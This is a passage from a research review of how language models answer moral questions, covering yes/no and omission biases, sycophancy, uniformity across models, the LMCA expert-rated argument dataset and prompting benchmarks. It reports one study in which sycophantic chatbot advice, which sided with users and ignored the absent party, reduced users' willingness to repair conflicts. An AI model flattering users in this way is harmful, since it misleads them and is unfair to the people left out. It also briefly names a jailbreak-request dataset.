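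Providers also choose how much a model reasons by default. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found that models on a low-effort setting often did no reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 did none on 99.1% of calls, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 96.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 60.5%. When Sonnet 4.6 was given a reasoning budget of about 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven tokens. The questions were familiar moral dilemmas with short answers, and a request for an essay might have led to more reasoning. Still, users can't assume that a model has reasoned about their question just because it has a "thinking" setting.

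### Inaction and the word "no"

The best-known study of unprompted moral judgments is *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. It compared several models with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people on the nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. On the other 13, which set the greater good against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger *omission bias*, or preference for doing nothing, than people did.

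In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues varied the wording so that "no" sometimes meant acting. Most models leaned toward inaction and also toward answering "no", while people did not lean toward "no". In an example from 404 Media, someone is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call, so its advice depends on the wording. A third study, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

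To find the cause, the fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 (described in Dolan 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The version Meta trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version fresh from pretraining did not, nor did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. This is the most direct evidence that chat training can make default moral answers worse. However, it comes from one family of models, and a model fresh from pretraining follows instructions unreliably, so its answers may have been too erratic to reveal a consistent bias.

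Later work suggests that part of the problem is the answer format. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) replaced neutral A/B questions in English with yes/no questions, and the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted moral judgments. It concludes that earlier findings about the moral preferences of language models do not hold up.

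Huang separated the possible causes in 1.35 million trials with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The trials varied whether the question asked if the model approved of an action or opposed it, and whether "yes" or "no" came first in the list of answers. With thinking off and "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull toward "no" of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. With "no" first, the pull works out at 0.49. The average of the two, 0.70, is the effect of the word "no", and half the difference, 0.21, is the effect of appearing last.

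Almost none of that pull reflected a preference for rejecting the proposal itself. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off looked nearly unbiased on the approve and oppose questions, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it had a pull of 0.42 toward whichever answer affirmed the question.

These quirks largely disappeared when Huang asked models to state a decision in their own words. Their decisions agreed well with their ratings of the same actions on numerical scales. Ordinary users seldom demand a one-word answer, so they are probably less likely to encounter the quirks. The models also committed to a course of action in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies, which suggests that they readily make a decision when someone asks what they would do.

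A yes/no format can still make it hard to tell whether a model prefers inaction or just the word "no". Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend is waiting for permission to end its suffering. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver steps in. A model that answers "no" in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, but a model that simply favors the word "no" would get the same score, because "no" means inaction in both versions.

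A model that answered Lee and colleagues' dilemmas by flipping a coin would say "no" twice in 25% of cases and "yes" twice in another 25%, so the clearest sign of bias is a difference between the two rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "no" twice in 17.9% of cases and "yes" twice in 0.5%. For GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, the figures were 25.2% and 2.3%. GPT-4o said "no" twice in 6.0% and "yes" twice in 8.7%, so it had no overall lean toward inaction. The dilemmas were unusually difficult because the researchers kept only those on which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher gave conflicting verdicts. Across the eight models in the main test, 30% of answers to these dilemmas were "no" twice, compared with about 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

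### Agreement with the user

People who ask for personal advice usually describe a conflict from their own side, so a reply that accepts their account can be unfair to someone who isn't there. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that advice from a sycophantic model made participants significantly less willing to repair the conflict than advice from a non-sycophantic one. In two of its experiments, participants still rated the sycophantic model's replies as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

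One possible reason is that the sycophantic model's replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. A moral philosopher would see this as a failure to notice a morally relevant feature, and a user who has left out the other side of the story is unlikely to notice the omission. In some conflicts the user is in the right and has nothing to repair, so a lower willingness to make amends doesn't prove that any particular advice was bad. But the ratings are worrying whoever was right, because a developer who trains on them may be rewarding the model for ignoring the other person.

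### Similar answers from different models

A user who distrusts one chatbot's answer may get much the same answer from another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared numerical representations of the replies' meaning, with 1 as the maximum similarity. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8. Replies from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

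Replies can score as highly similar even when their ideas differ. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" are different metaphors, but both are short sentences about time. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that Jiang and colleagues mainly used replies to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such replies naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some uniformity remains after this correction.

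The metaphors were repetitive. Of the replies that Jiang and colleagues supplied from 43 models, 90.2% compared time to a river. But people have made the same comparison since antiquity, and neither study has a reliable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but abandoned it because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

Neither study focused on moral questions, where uniformity is harder to interpret. Ten models might all raise the same objection to utilitarianism because it is the best one, or because it is the most common one in their training text. In the second case, their agreement adds little to the first answer. A user who sees only the answers can't tell which reason applies.

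### What people without expertise obtain

How much the default matters depends on how people ask, and there seems to be no published count of how they phrase moral questions. The closest data come from Jiang and colleagues, who sorted 37,426 real requests to GPT-4 and found that 26,070 invited many different answers. About 22.6% of these were analytical or interpretive questions and 22.2% concerned hypothetical scenarios, with some requests in several categories. "Ethical" was a prominent keyword among the further categories they found. But they kept only single English requests of 15 to 200 characters, roughly 35 words at most, so the data can't show how common long, careful prompts are.

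Users can also lose much of what a model has to offer. In a medical study at Oxford, Bean and colleagues found that language models alone named the relevant conditions far more often than people using the models did. The researchers could measure this loss because medicine has ground truth, so the study is only an analogy for ethics. But the same loss could easily happen with moral advice. A user might omit the most important fact, or overlook the right consideration when it appears in the reply. A later test may reveal a medical mistake, but there is no comparable test for a bad moral argument.

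A trial could measure how much a better default would help. It could use the design of the Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), which studied errors of judgment by giving some people no chatbot, others an ordinary one, and others one instructed in advance to help them avoid bias. For moral questions, a philosopher could write the instructions, but would have to do so before seeing any participant's problem. Experts could then grade the participants' own reasoning, rather than the chatbot's, without knowing which group each person was in.

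### The same models under other instructions

Most of this research describes default behavior well but doesn't test ways to improve it, so it can't show how large the elicitation gap is. Where researchers did give the same model different instructions or settings, they measured consistency or variety rather than the quality of the arguments.

Lee and colleagues tried four alternatives to their standard instruction, which allowed only "yes" or "no". These are the averages for eight models:

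| Instruction | "No" to both versions (%) | "Yes" to both versions (%) | Same outcome favored in both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only "yes" or "no" | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
| Think step by step | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 |
| Answer, imagine the reverse situation, answer again | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 |

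Step-by-step reasoning removed the average lean toward inaction, but the models still contradicted themselves in 28% of cases, down from 36%. Arguing for the opposite view made them less consistent, even though it sounds like good philosophical practice. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to an answer first may then use its reasoning to defend it. Effects also varied between models. Stating a principle first cut double "no" answers from 30% to 6% for one version of Google's Gemma but raised them from 49% to 90% for a small version of Llama. The comparison probably exaggerates what a user would gain from step-by-step prompting, because chatbots aren't normally told to answer in one word.

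Huang's comparison of settings is closer to a choice users face. Turning on thinking reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's pull toward "no" from 0.91 to about 0.21. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Luna barely changed, though that model's hidden preference for affirmative answers fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest effort tested.

Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five rewordings made the replies more varied by most of the study's measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of classifiable replies that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

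## Expert-rated arguments as a test of conceptual reasoning

Somebody has to judge the arguments to find out how good a model's reasoning is, and not just how consistent or varied. Cooper and colleagues built the LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset for this purpose. It contains texts that take a position, critiques of those texts, and expert ratings of the critiques. A model reads a position and a critique, then rates the critique. It scores well if its ratings are close to the experts'.

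LMCA therefore tests whether a model can recognize a good argument, not whether it can write one, though a model that can't tell a good objection from a bad one probably won't write good ones reliably. The September 2025 version had 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques.

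### Why rate arguments and not conclusions

Cooper and colleagues admit that they have little theory to explain why arguments should be easier to grade than conclusions. Their evidence is mostly historical. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and philosophy textbooks mainly teach those arguments.

Grading is easier when the text supplies some context. One position in the dataset holds that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to "person-affecting" views, on which an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Selecting the deaf child does not make that child worse off, because the child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find such views intuitive, but philosophers know of serious problems with them. A rater who ignores those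 problems will think the critique fairly strong, while one who considers them will give it a lower score. If the position text had discussed the problems, the raters would have had less reason to disagree.

Disputes about conclusions can still affect the ratings. If a position depends on God's existence and a critique only denies that God exists, the rater more or less has to take a side. According to Cooper and colleagues, such disputes caused much less disagreement than differences in how raters interpreted the texts.

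### The seven ratings

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down what the critique means |
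| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to an argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

The rubric defines centrality and strength quite precisely. Suppose someone's position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X would lower the chance of Z by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique is 60% successful against X, its strength is 0.6 and the product of the two scores is 0.2. Someone who had found the position compelling should then lose about a fifth of their confidence in it. To get the overall score, the rater starts from this product and adjusts it for things like insight, errors and padding.

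The product of the two scores is more reliable than either score alone. Suppose a critique says that a voting system fails an extremely important criterion, but the criterion is actually unimportant. A rater could call this a weak attack on a central claim or a successful attack on a peripheral one. Both descriptions are reasonable and give similar products, so Cooper and colleagues use only the product when they compare raters or score models.

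The rubric also contains conventions that another philosopher might not choose. A critique usually gets zero for strength if it consists only of a complaint that the position fails to justify its claims, or only of a report of what most philosophers think. If a position has two equally plausible readings and the critique refutes just one, it should get a very low score. A seminar leader might be more generous to a student whose objection made the author clarify which reading they meant.

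### How far the experts agree

Rating a short position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes on average, and *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, an earlier announcement from the same group, mentions ratings that took more than half an hour. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld 211, Alexander Kastner 130, Linh Chi Nguyen 103, Lukas Gloor 43 and Lukas Finnveden 25. Since a model's score depends so heavily on Cooper's judgment, it matters whether other people share it.

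To check this, four of the raters scored the same 52 critiques of 19 positions, and Gloor and Finnveden scored some of the critiques. At first, nobody saw anyone else's ratings. The group then spent 7 to 8 hours in two meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only for reasons related to the argument, not because others disagreed.

Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of their differences. The overall score counts for 50%, the product of strength and centrality for 20%, correctness and clarity for 10% each, and the remaining two ratings for 5% each. If the expert found a critique very unclear, only clarity and the overall score count. The experts' first ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the average of everyone's final ratings, and their final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 away. GPT-5's ratings, the best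 of any model at the time, were 0.169 away.

This comparison slightly favors the experts, because each expert's final ratings are part of the average. With four raters, correcting for this could raise an expert's figure by up to a third. The worst set of first ratings would then be about as good as GPT-5's, while the final ratings would still be much better. A fairer comparison uses the 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Emery Cooper rated. Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 away from Cooper's first ratings, and GPT-5's were 0.208 away.

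Much of the initial distance seems to have come from careless mistakes. Emery Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the final average, and the distance fell to 0.077 after she rechecked most of them before the discussion. She had models' ratings to check against, but these seemed to help much less than looking again.

Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. One concerned the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The objection in the critique is that it would be odd to call someone born without legs free to walk, but someone whose government removed their legs at birth unfree to walk. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the rater found the comparison. Another disagreement concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households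 if necessary. The objection in that critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether anyone who made such a proposal would already have taken that right into account.

On at least one critique, raters who held opposite views about its conclusion agreed closely on its strength. The approach depends on this kind of agreement, but the evidence would be more convincing with many such cases and with raters who have less in common. The four who did most of the rating now work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have agreed less.

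### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that a description of how things are cannot by itself establish how they ought to be. One text in LMCA offers a proposed counterexample. Its premises, both presented as purely descriptive, are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

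One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so even someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique is that the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, implies the moral claim that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The same experts gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

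Claude Opus 4 rated the bad critique 0.9. Its reasoning included the fact that defeats the critique, which is that the first premise "describes a belief". Within the next few lines, the model concluded that the premise brings in moral content anyway, called this a well-known fallacy and gave the critique full marks for correctness. Its loss on this item, measured against Emery Cooper's ratings, was 0.73, compared with an average of 0.242 across the dataset.

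Looking for a hidden "ought" is usually the right way to respond to such arguments. The bad critique closely resembles a good one, so the model may not have checked whether it applied. Cooper and colleagues describe hasty mistakes like this one as fairly typical.

Few-shot prompts prevent some of these mistakes, but Cooper and colleagues give no figures for the effect, and the only prompt in their appendices is a simple baseline. In the dataset announcement, the group mentions "extensive prompt optimization" to bring models' ratings closer to the human ones and offers its prompts on request, but doesn't say how much they help. The group has presumably measured the effect of expert prompting on this task, and the results would be very useful.

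Even the baseline prompt defines scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and instructs the model to consider insight, precision and errors and to think step by step. Someone who pastes in an argument and asks "Is this a good objection?" provides none of this guidance, so the published scores probably overstate how well models judge arguments by default.

### Scoring a model against the experts

The main score in the 2025 results is the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, which compares the model's ratings with the expert's on every pair of critiques of the same position. If the model rates the expert's preferred critique higher, the loss is zero. If it rates the other one higher, the loss is the difference between the expert's two scores. If it rates them equally, the loss is half that difference. The error is the average of these losses, taken first over the pairs for each position and then over positions.

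Suppose an expert gives three critiques 0.95, 0.35 and 0, and a model gives them 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9:

| Pair | Difference in expert scores | Model's preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.60 | Same as the expert's | 0 |
| First and third | 0.95 | None | 0.475 |
| Second and third | 0.35 | Opposite | 0.35 |

The error is (0 + 0.475 + 0.35)/3 = 0.275. A model that ranked the critiques at random would lose half of each difference on average, for an error of about 0.317. This model was nearly right about two of the three critiques but does only slightly better than chance, because overrating one worthless critique greatly increases the error. Opus 4 made the same kind of mistake with Aunt Dahlia.

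The measure ignores how high a model's ratings are overall, since adding 0.05 to every rating would leave their order unchanged. It also gives little weight to pairs that the expert rated nearly equal. If the expert's scores are 0.45 and 0.43, a model can lose at most 0.02, which is sensible because a difference that small is probably noise. However, the measure can't use the 163 of 442 positions that had only one rated critique.

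A more serious problem is that a model could improve its score by guessing who wrote each critique instead of judging the argument. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong. The raters didn't see the source either, but they could often tell when a language model had written something, and this may have influenced their ratings somewhat.

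### Results with and without reasoning

In the 2025 results, GPT-5 had the lowest error (0.080), compared with 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.173 for random ratings. The margins of error were around 0.02, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. Within each company, newer and larger models generally did better. The results showed no sign that training to please users or to be safe had made the stronger models worse judges than the weaker ones, though it may still have made them worse than they would have been without it.

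Thinking mode made little difference across ten comparisons of models with and without it. The error was lower with thinking in six, higher in three and the same in one. For Claude Opus 4 it fell from 0.099 to 0.094, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that the benefits of training on mathematics and code don't carry over to philosophy.

A simpler explanation for part of this result is that the baseline prompt asked every model to think step by step, so the models without thinking mode also wrote out their reasoning. The comparison shows that the two ways of reasoning worked about equally well, but it doesn't show whether reasoning helps at all.

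*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later study using LMCA, has a better comparison of ratings with and without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8's error was 0.0651 without reasoning and 0.0501 with it, a 23% reduction. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, reasoning reduced the error by 8%, from 0.1082 to 0.0997. The study averaged eight of Opus's ratings without reasoning and only three with it, so Opus's improvement isn't due to extra averaging.

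This was a small test, and the study gives no margins of error for it. It also may not have used the same critiques as the 2025 ranking, so Opus 4.8's score without reasoning, though 0.015 higher than GPT-5's, doesn't establish that it is the better judge. But the test does suggest that a strong model judges arguments worse when it answers immediately. Huang found that some models on a low-effort setting answer moral dilemmas immediately most of the time.

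### A judge trained on expert ratings

The same study mainly tested whether a little training on expert ratings would make a model a better judge. The researchers first changed the prompt so that Qwen 3.6-27B had to reply with a single digit from 0 to 9. They then averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. For example, if the model gives a 60% chance to 7 and a 40% chance to 2, its rating is 5. This method needs no written reasoning and gives the same result every time. It also makes the expert data easier to use, because LMCA has plenty of ratings but few explanations, and experts would take far longer to write example reasoning for every critique than to rate it.

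During training, the target for each critique was a bell-shaped probability distribution centered on the expert's rating, so the model was penalized only slightly for a near miss. This target also kept the model from matching a middling rating by splitting its probability between the lowest and highest digits. The researchers trained a small add-on and left the model's original weights unchanged. They repeated the experiment on five different splits of the critiques into training and test sets, with three passes through the training set each time.

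The error on the test critiques fell in all five divisions. Training closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen and Opus 4.8, and the trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a follow-up on one of the five divisions, the researchers trained for twelve passes and got a much larger improvement:

| Version of Qwen 3.6-27B | Error on English critiques | Error on Mandarin translations |
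|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| After 3 passes | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| After 12 passes | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The longer run halved the error with only 262 training critiques, compared with 343 for the shorter run. Letting the untrained model reason had reduced the error by 8%. The longer run used only one of the five splits of the data, and the other four might show a smaller gain.

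Most of the improvement was on weak critiques. In one set of test critiques, the experts scored 100 at 0.1 or less, including 58 written by models. The untrained Qwen gave the model-written ones an average score of 0.72 and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or more. It gave the human-written ones an average of 0.62 and scored 10% of them at 0.9 or more. After training, it scored none of the 100 at 0.9 or more.

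These figures are worrying for anyone who asks a chatbot whether an objection works. They probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Cooper and colleagues used model judges to find critiques for the dataset and deliberately included some that the judges had wrongly praised. But the critiques weren't selected to fool this version of Qwen, and it also rated weak human-written critiques far too highly.

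To test whether the model had just learned to recognize a style, the researchers had it rate rewritten versions and Mandarin translations of the critiques. It still did better than the untrained model on the rewrites. On the translations, it did worse than the untrained model in two of the five divisions, though results from longer training suggest that this was partly because three passes weren't enough.

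### Whether the models were "under-elicited"

The researchers conclude that models "seem pretty under-elicited on conceptual reasoning", meaning that Qwen could already largely tell good arguments from bad ones and the training got it to do so. The model may instead have found a shortcut that happens to work on this dataset, or learned what these particular raters like.

The rewrites rule out the crudest shortcuts, such as favorite phrases, but not features that survive a paraphrase. A critique that makes a generic point without an example stays generic when translated into Mandarin, and on LMCA a generic critique is likely to be a bad one. The researchers acknowledge that the model may rely on such features. The untrained model's ratings hardly changed when the wording did, so wording was probably never the main reason for its mistakes. A general lowering of scores can't explain the gain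 either, because it doesn't affect the ranking error. A more demanding test would measure the improvement separately among human-written and model-written critiques, so that guessing the author wouldn't help.

It is harder to rule out that the model learned the raters' standards. The prompt explained the overall score but left out most of the rubric, including the rule about ambiguous positions. Qwen may have initially given 0.6 to an objection to one plausible reading, then learned from the ratings to give it 0.1. It would then agree more with the experts without understanding the objection any better. The size of the training set is consistent with this. If experts score critiques in hundredths, there are 101 possible ratings, and 262 ratings carry at most about 1,750 bits of information, equivalent to about 220 characters of plain text. That is too little to teach a model philosophy, which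 supports the view that the ability was already there, but it is enough to convey an instruction such as "be harsh on generic points, and assume the worst reading".

Two experiments would help to separate these explanations. The first is to give the untrained model the full rubric and some rated examples. If its error fell almost as far as the trained model's, explaining the task properly would achieve most of the gain without training. The second is to train on one group's ratings and test on another's, preferably those of philosophers who have never worked with the first group. Emery Cooper's colleagues largely agree with her, so the trained model hasn't just learned one person's quirks, but it may have learned the group's. It would also help to know whether the training improves the arguments that the model writes. The researchers would like to use such judges as reward models to improve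 models' arguments, but they expect models to find ways to score highly without reasoning better.

The conclusion seems right in a limited sense, because so little data probably couldn't have halved the error on unfamiliar critiques, including translated ones, unless the model already represented much of what makes a critique good or bad. Its default ratings were therefore a poor guide to how well it could judge critiques. It is still unclear how much of the improvement is better reasoning, and the gap between default ratings and ability could be smaller for a stronger model. With written reasoning and no special training, Opus 4.8 had about the same error as Qwen had after twelve training passes, although the two figures may come from different critiques.

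### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined an enlarged LMCA with two other tests to make the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA counts for 60% of a model's score. ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are logically consistent, and DTBench, a set of decision theory questions, count for 20% each. LMCA now has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 expert ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments.

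According to Epoch AI, a research organization that also publishes the results, the LMCA score in the index is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. A model gets 100 if its ratings rise and fall exactly in line with the experts', and about 0 if they are unrelated. The score isn't comparable with the 2025 ranking error. Unlike the ranking error, it compares critiques of different positions, which uses more of the data but could also let a model raise its score by noticing that some positions have mostly model-written critiques.

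The experts' own ratings contain errors, so even a perfect judge wouldn't match them exactly. Based on how well the experts agree, Cooper and colleagues estimate that such a judge would score about 85 on LMCA. It could score about 100 on each of the other two tests, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Two of the index's six authors work at Anthropic, which makes Opus 5. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling on LMCA in about a year.

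Models already score close to the maximum on DTBench. Its questions concern situations in which an agent's decision is evidence about what someone else has done or will do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a second box containing $1,000. Some decision theorists would take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always get the million. Others would take both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed.

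DTBench separates questions like this one, which have no agreed answer, from questions that have one. According to Epoch AI, it has 130 questions on a model's attitudes and 407 on its capabilities, and only the capability questions count toward the score. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both types from a set of Newcomb-like questions. One attitude question asks what to do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. One capability question asks whether Alice, who is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, should buy a sleep mask so that she can't see into them.

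Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, compared with 40% expected from guessing. So models can reason very well about a highly abstract part of philosophy when the questions have correct answers, but they have more room to improve at judging how good an argument is. This difference fits the idea that training works best when a computer can check the answers, though multiple-choice questions may also be easier than rating critiques.

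The index measures elicited performance. Cooper and colleagues ran every model at its maximum effort level and token limit, which is sensible if the aim is to find out how much models could help with difficult research, but most people asking a chatbot about ethics don't use those settings. When Fable 5 refused to answer a question, Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answer instead. Fable 5's overall score therefore partly reflects Opus 5's answers, which a user wouldn't automatically get after a refusal.

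Researchers could fairly easily use the same questions to measure how well models judge arguments by default. They could run each model at its product's standard effort level, ask plainly how good each objection is, and report refusals separately. The difference between the resulting score and the index score would be an elicitation gap for judging arguments. Judging by the published results, nobody has measured it.

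Cooper and colleagues have also found a way to test how well models write arguments. When a position already has three rated critiques, one model writes a fourth, and a second model rates it using the rubric, with the other three as examples. They describe these ratings as fairly accurate but don't give a figure. They hope to add this test to the index, which would bring the index closer to what users ask of chatbots.

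### When a token limit cuts the reasoning short

Settings can also make a model look worse than it is. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) trained four open-weight models to be cautious with money and other resources, then used LMCA to check whether this had damaged their judgment. The models had 1,024 tokens in which to reason step by step and then give all seven ratings. Almost all responses from Google's Gemma models fit within this limit, but most responses from Qwen3.8-27B ran out of tokens mid-reasoning, before giving any ratings.

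The scoring rule left out responses without a full set of ratings, so an average would have covered only the critiques that Qwen rated quickly, which may well have been the easier ones. Counting unfinished responses as failures would have been just as misleading, because it would have treated long answers as wrong. Dhoot and colleagues instead reran the Qwen models with 4,096 tokens on a smaller set of 324 critiques, and left these scores out of their results table because they weren't comparable with Gemma's. Their appendix contradicts itself on whether thinking mode was on for LMCA, which makes it harder to say how other settings would have changed the results.

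Training in caution made no measurable difference to the Gemma models' ratings. As a control, Dhoot and colleagues trained the same models to behave like the keeper of a small-town mineral collection, which moved their ratings further from the expert's. The average distance rose from 0.318 to 0.347 for the larger model and from 0.355 to 0.378 for the smaller one. These increases are small, but they suggest that training a model in a character with no connection to philosophy can make it a slightly worse judge of arguments.

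Attitudes toward decision theory were less stable. On DTBench's attitude questions, the smaller Qwen model originally agreed with evidential decision theory, which favors taking one box in Newcomb's problem, 63% of the time. After training in caution, it agreed 48% to 57% of the time, depending on how the character was described. The mineral keeper agreed 59% of the time, so some of the change may come from the training process itself. Either way, the model's answer to a disputed philosophical question depended partly on training unrelated to the arguments for that answer.

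## Prompting experiments and consistency tests on ethical and conceptual questions

LMCA measures how well a model judges arguments, but someone with a moral problem usually wants the model's own answer. Researchers can test whether a better prompt improves that answer by changing the prompt while keeping the model and questions the same. In an early attempt, the 2022 method MoralCoT had a model consider a rule's purpose, and who would gain or lose if it were broken, before judging whether breaking it was acceptable.

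### ProMoral-Bench

Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, ran an experiment of this kind on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, none of which is a recent model. They used four sets of test items:

- ETHICS has short everyday scenarios, and the model decides whether the behavior in them is acceptable.
- ETHICS-Contrast has 200 pairs, each with an ETHICS scenario and a slightly edited version. Half of the edits should reverse the verdict and half should leave it alone.
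- Scruples has conflicts from AITA, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The model blames the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or replies that it needs more information.
- WildJailbreak has harmful requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, along with harmless requests that a model should answer.

The study counts 11 prompting methods but reports results for ten. The simplest method states the task and the answer format. Some methods add to this instruction, for example with "think step by step", five solved examples, or a role that specifies what the model should value. Others have several stages. In self-correction, the model answers, looks for mistakes in its answer and revises it. In the thought experiment, the model writes and answers questions about matters such as intent, harm and consent, writes three summaries of what is at stake,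 and picks the best one before deciding.

These are the results on ETHICS for three of the models:

| Method | GPT-4.1 (% correct) | Claude Sonnet 4 (% correct) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 94.6 | 93.7 | 92.6 |
| "Think step by step" | 94.8 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Five examples | 95.2 | 93.9 | 91.2 |
| Five examples with short reasons | 95.9 | 91.1 | 91.5 |
| Role | 93.5 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
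| List criteria, then answer | 96.0 | 89.5 | 92.8 |
| Reason through stated values | 89.3 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Self-correction | 89.9 | 72.7 | 78.9 |
| Thought experiment | 90.0 | 82.0 | 72.4 |

The plain instruction has the highest average across the three models, 93.6%, and prompting with five examples is only 0.2 points behind. A user who knew the best method for each model would gain 1.4 points over the plain instruction with GPT-4.1 and 0.2 points with each of the others. Selection bias probably inflates these gains. Thomas and colleagues ran each test once and give no margins of error. The elicitation gap for these prompts on ETHICS is therefore close to zero, partly because the plain instruction leaves little room for improvement.

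Models have much more room to improve on Scruples. Gemini scored 60.0% when given five examples with short reasons, at least 11 points higher than with any other method. Claude also did best with this method, at 65.6%, while GPT-4.1 did best when assigned a role, at 59.6%.

### What a gain means when people supplied the answers

The answer keys for ETHICS and Scruples are human labels, so a higher score means closer agreement with the people who supplied them. For Scruples, those people were Reddit users, who are disproportionately young, male and Western, according to Thomas and colleagues. Suppose someone posts about skipping a sister's wedding over an unpaid debt. If Reddit users blamed the poster, a model that blames both siblings gets no credit, however good its reasons are.

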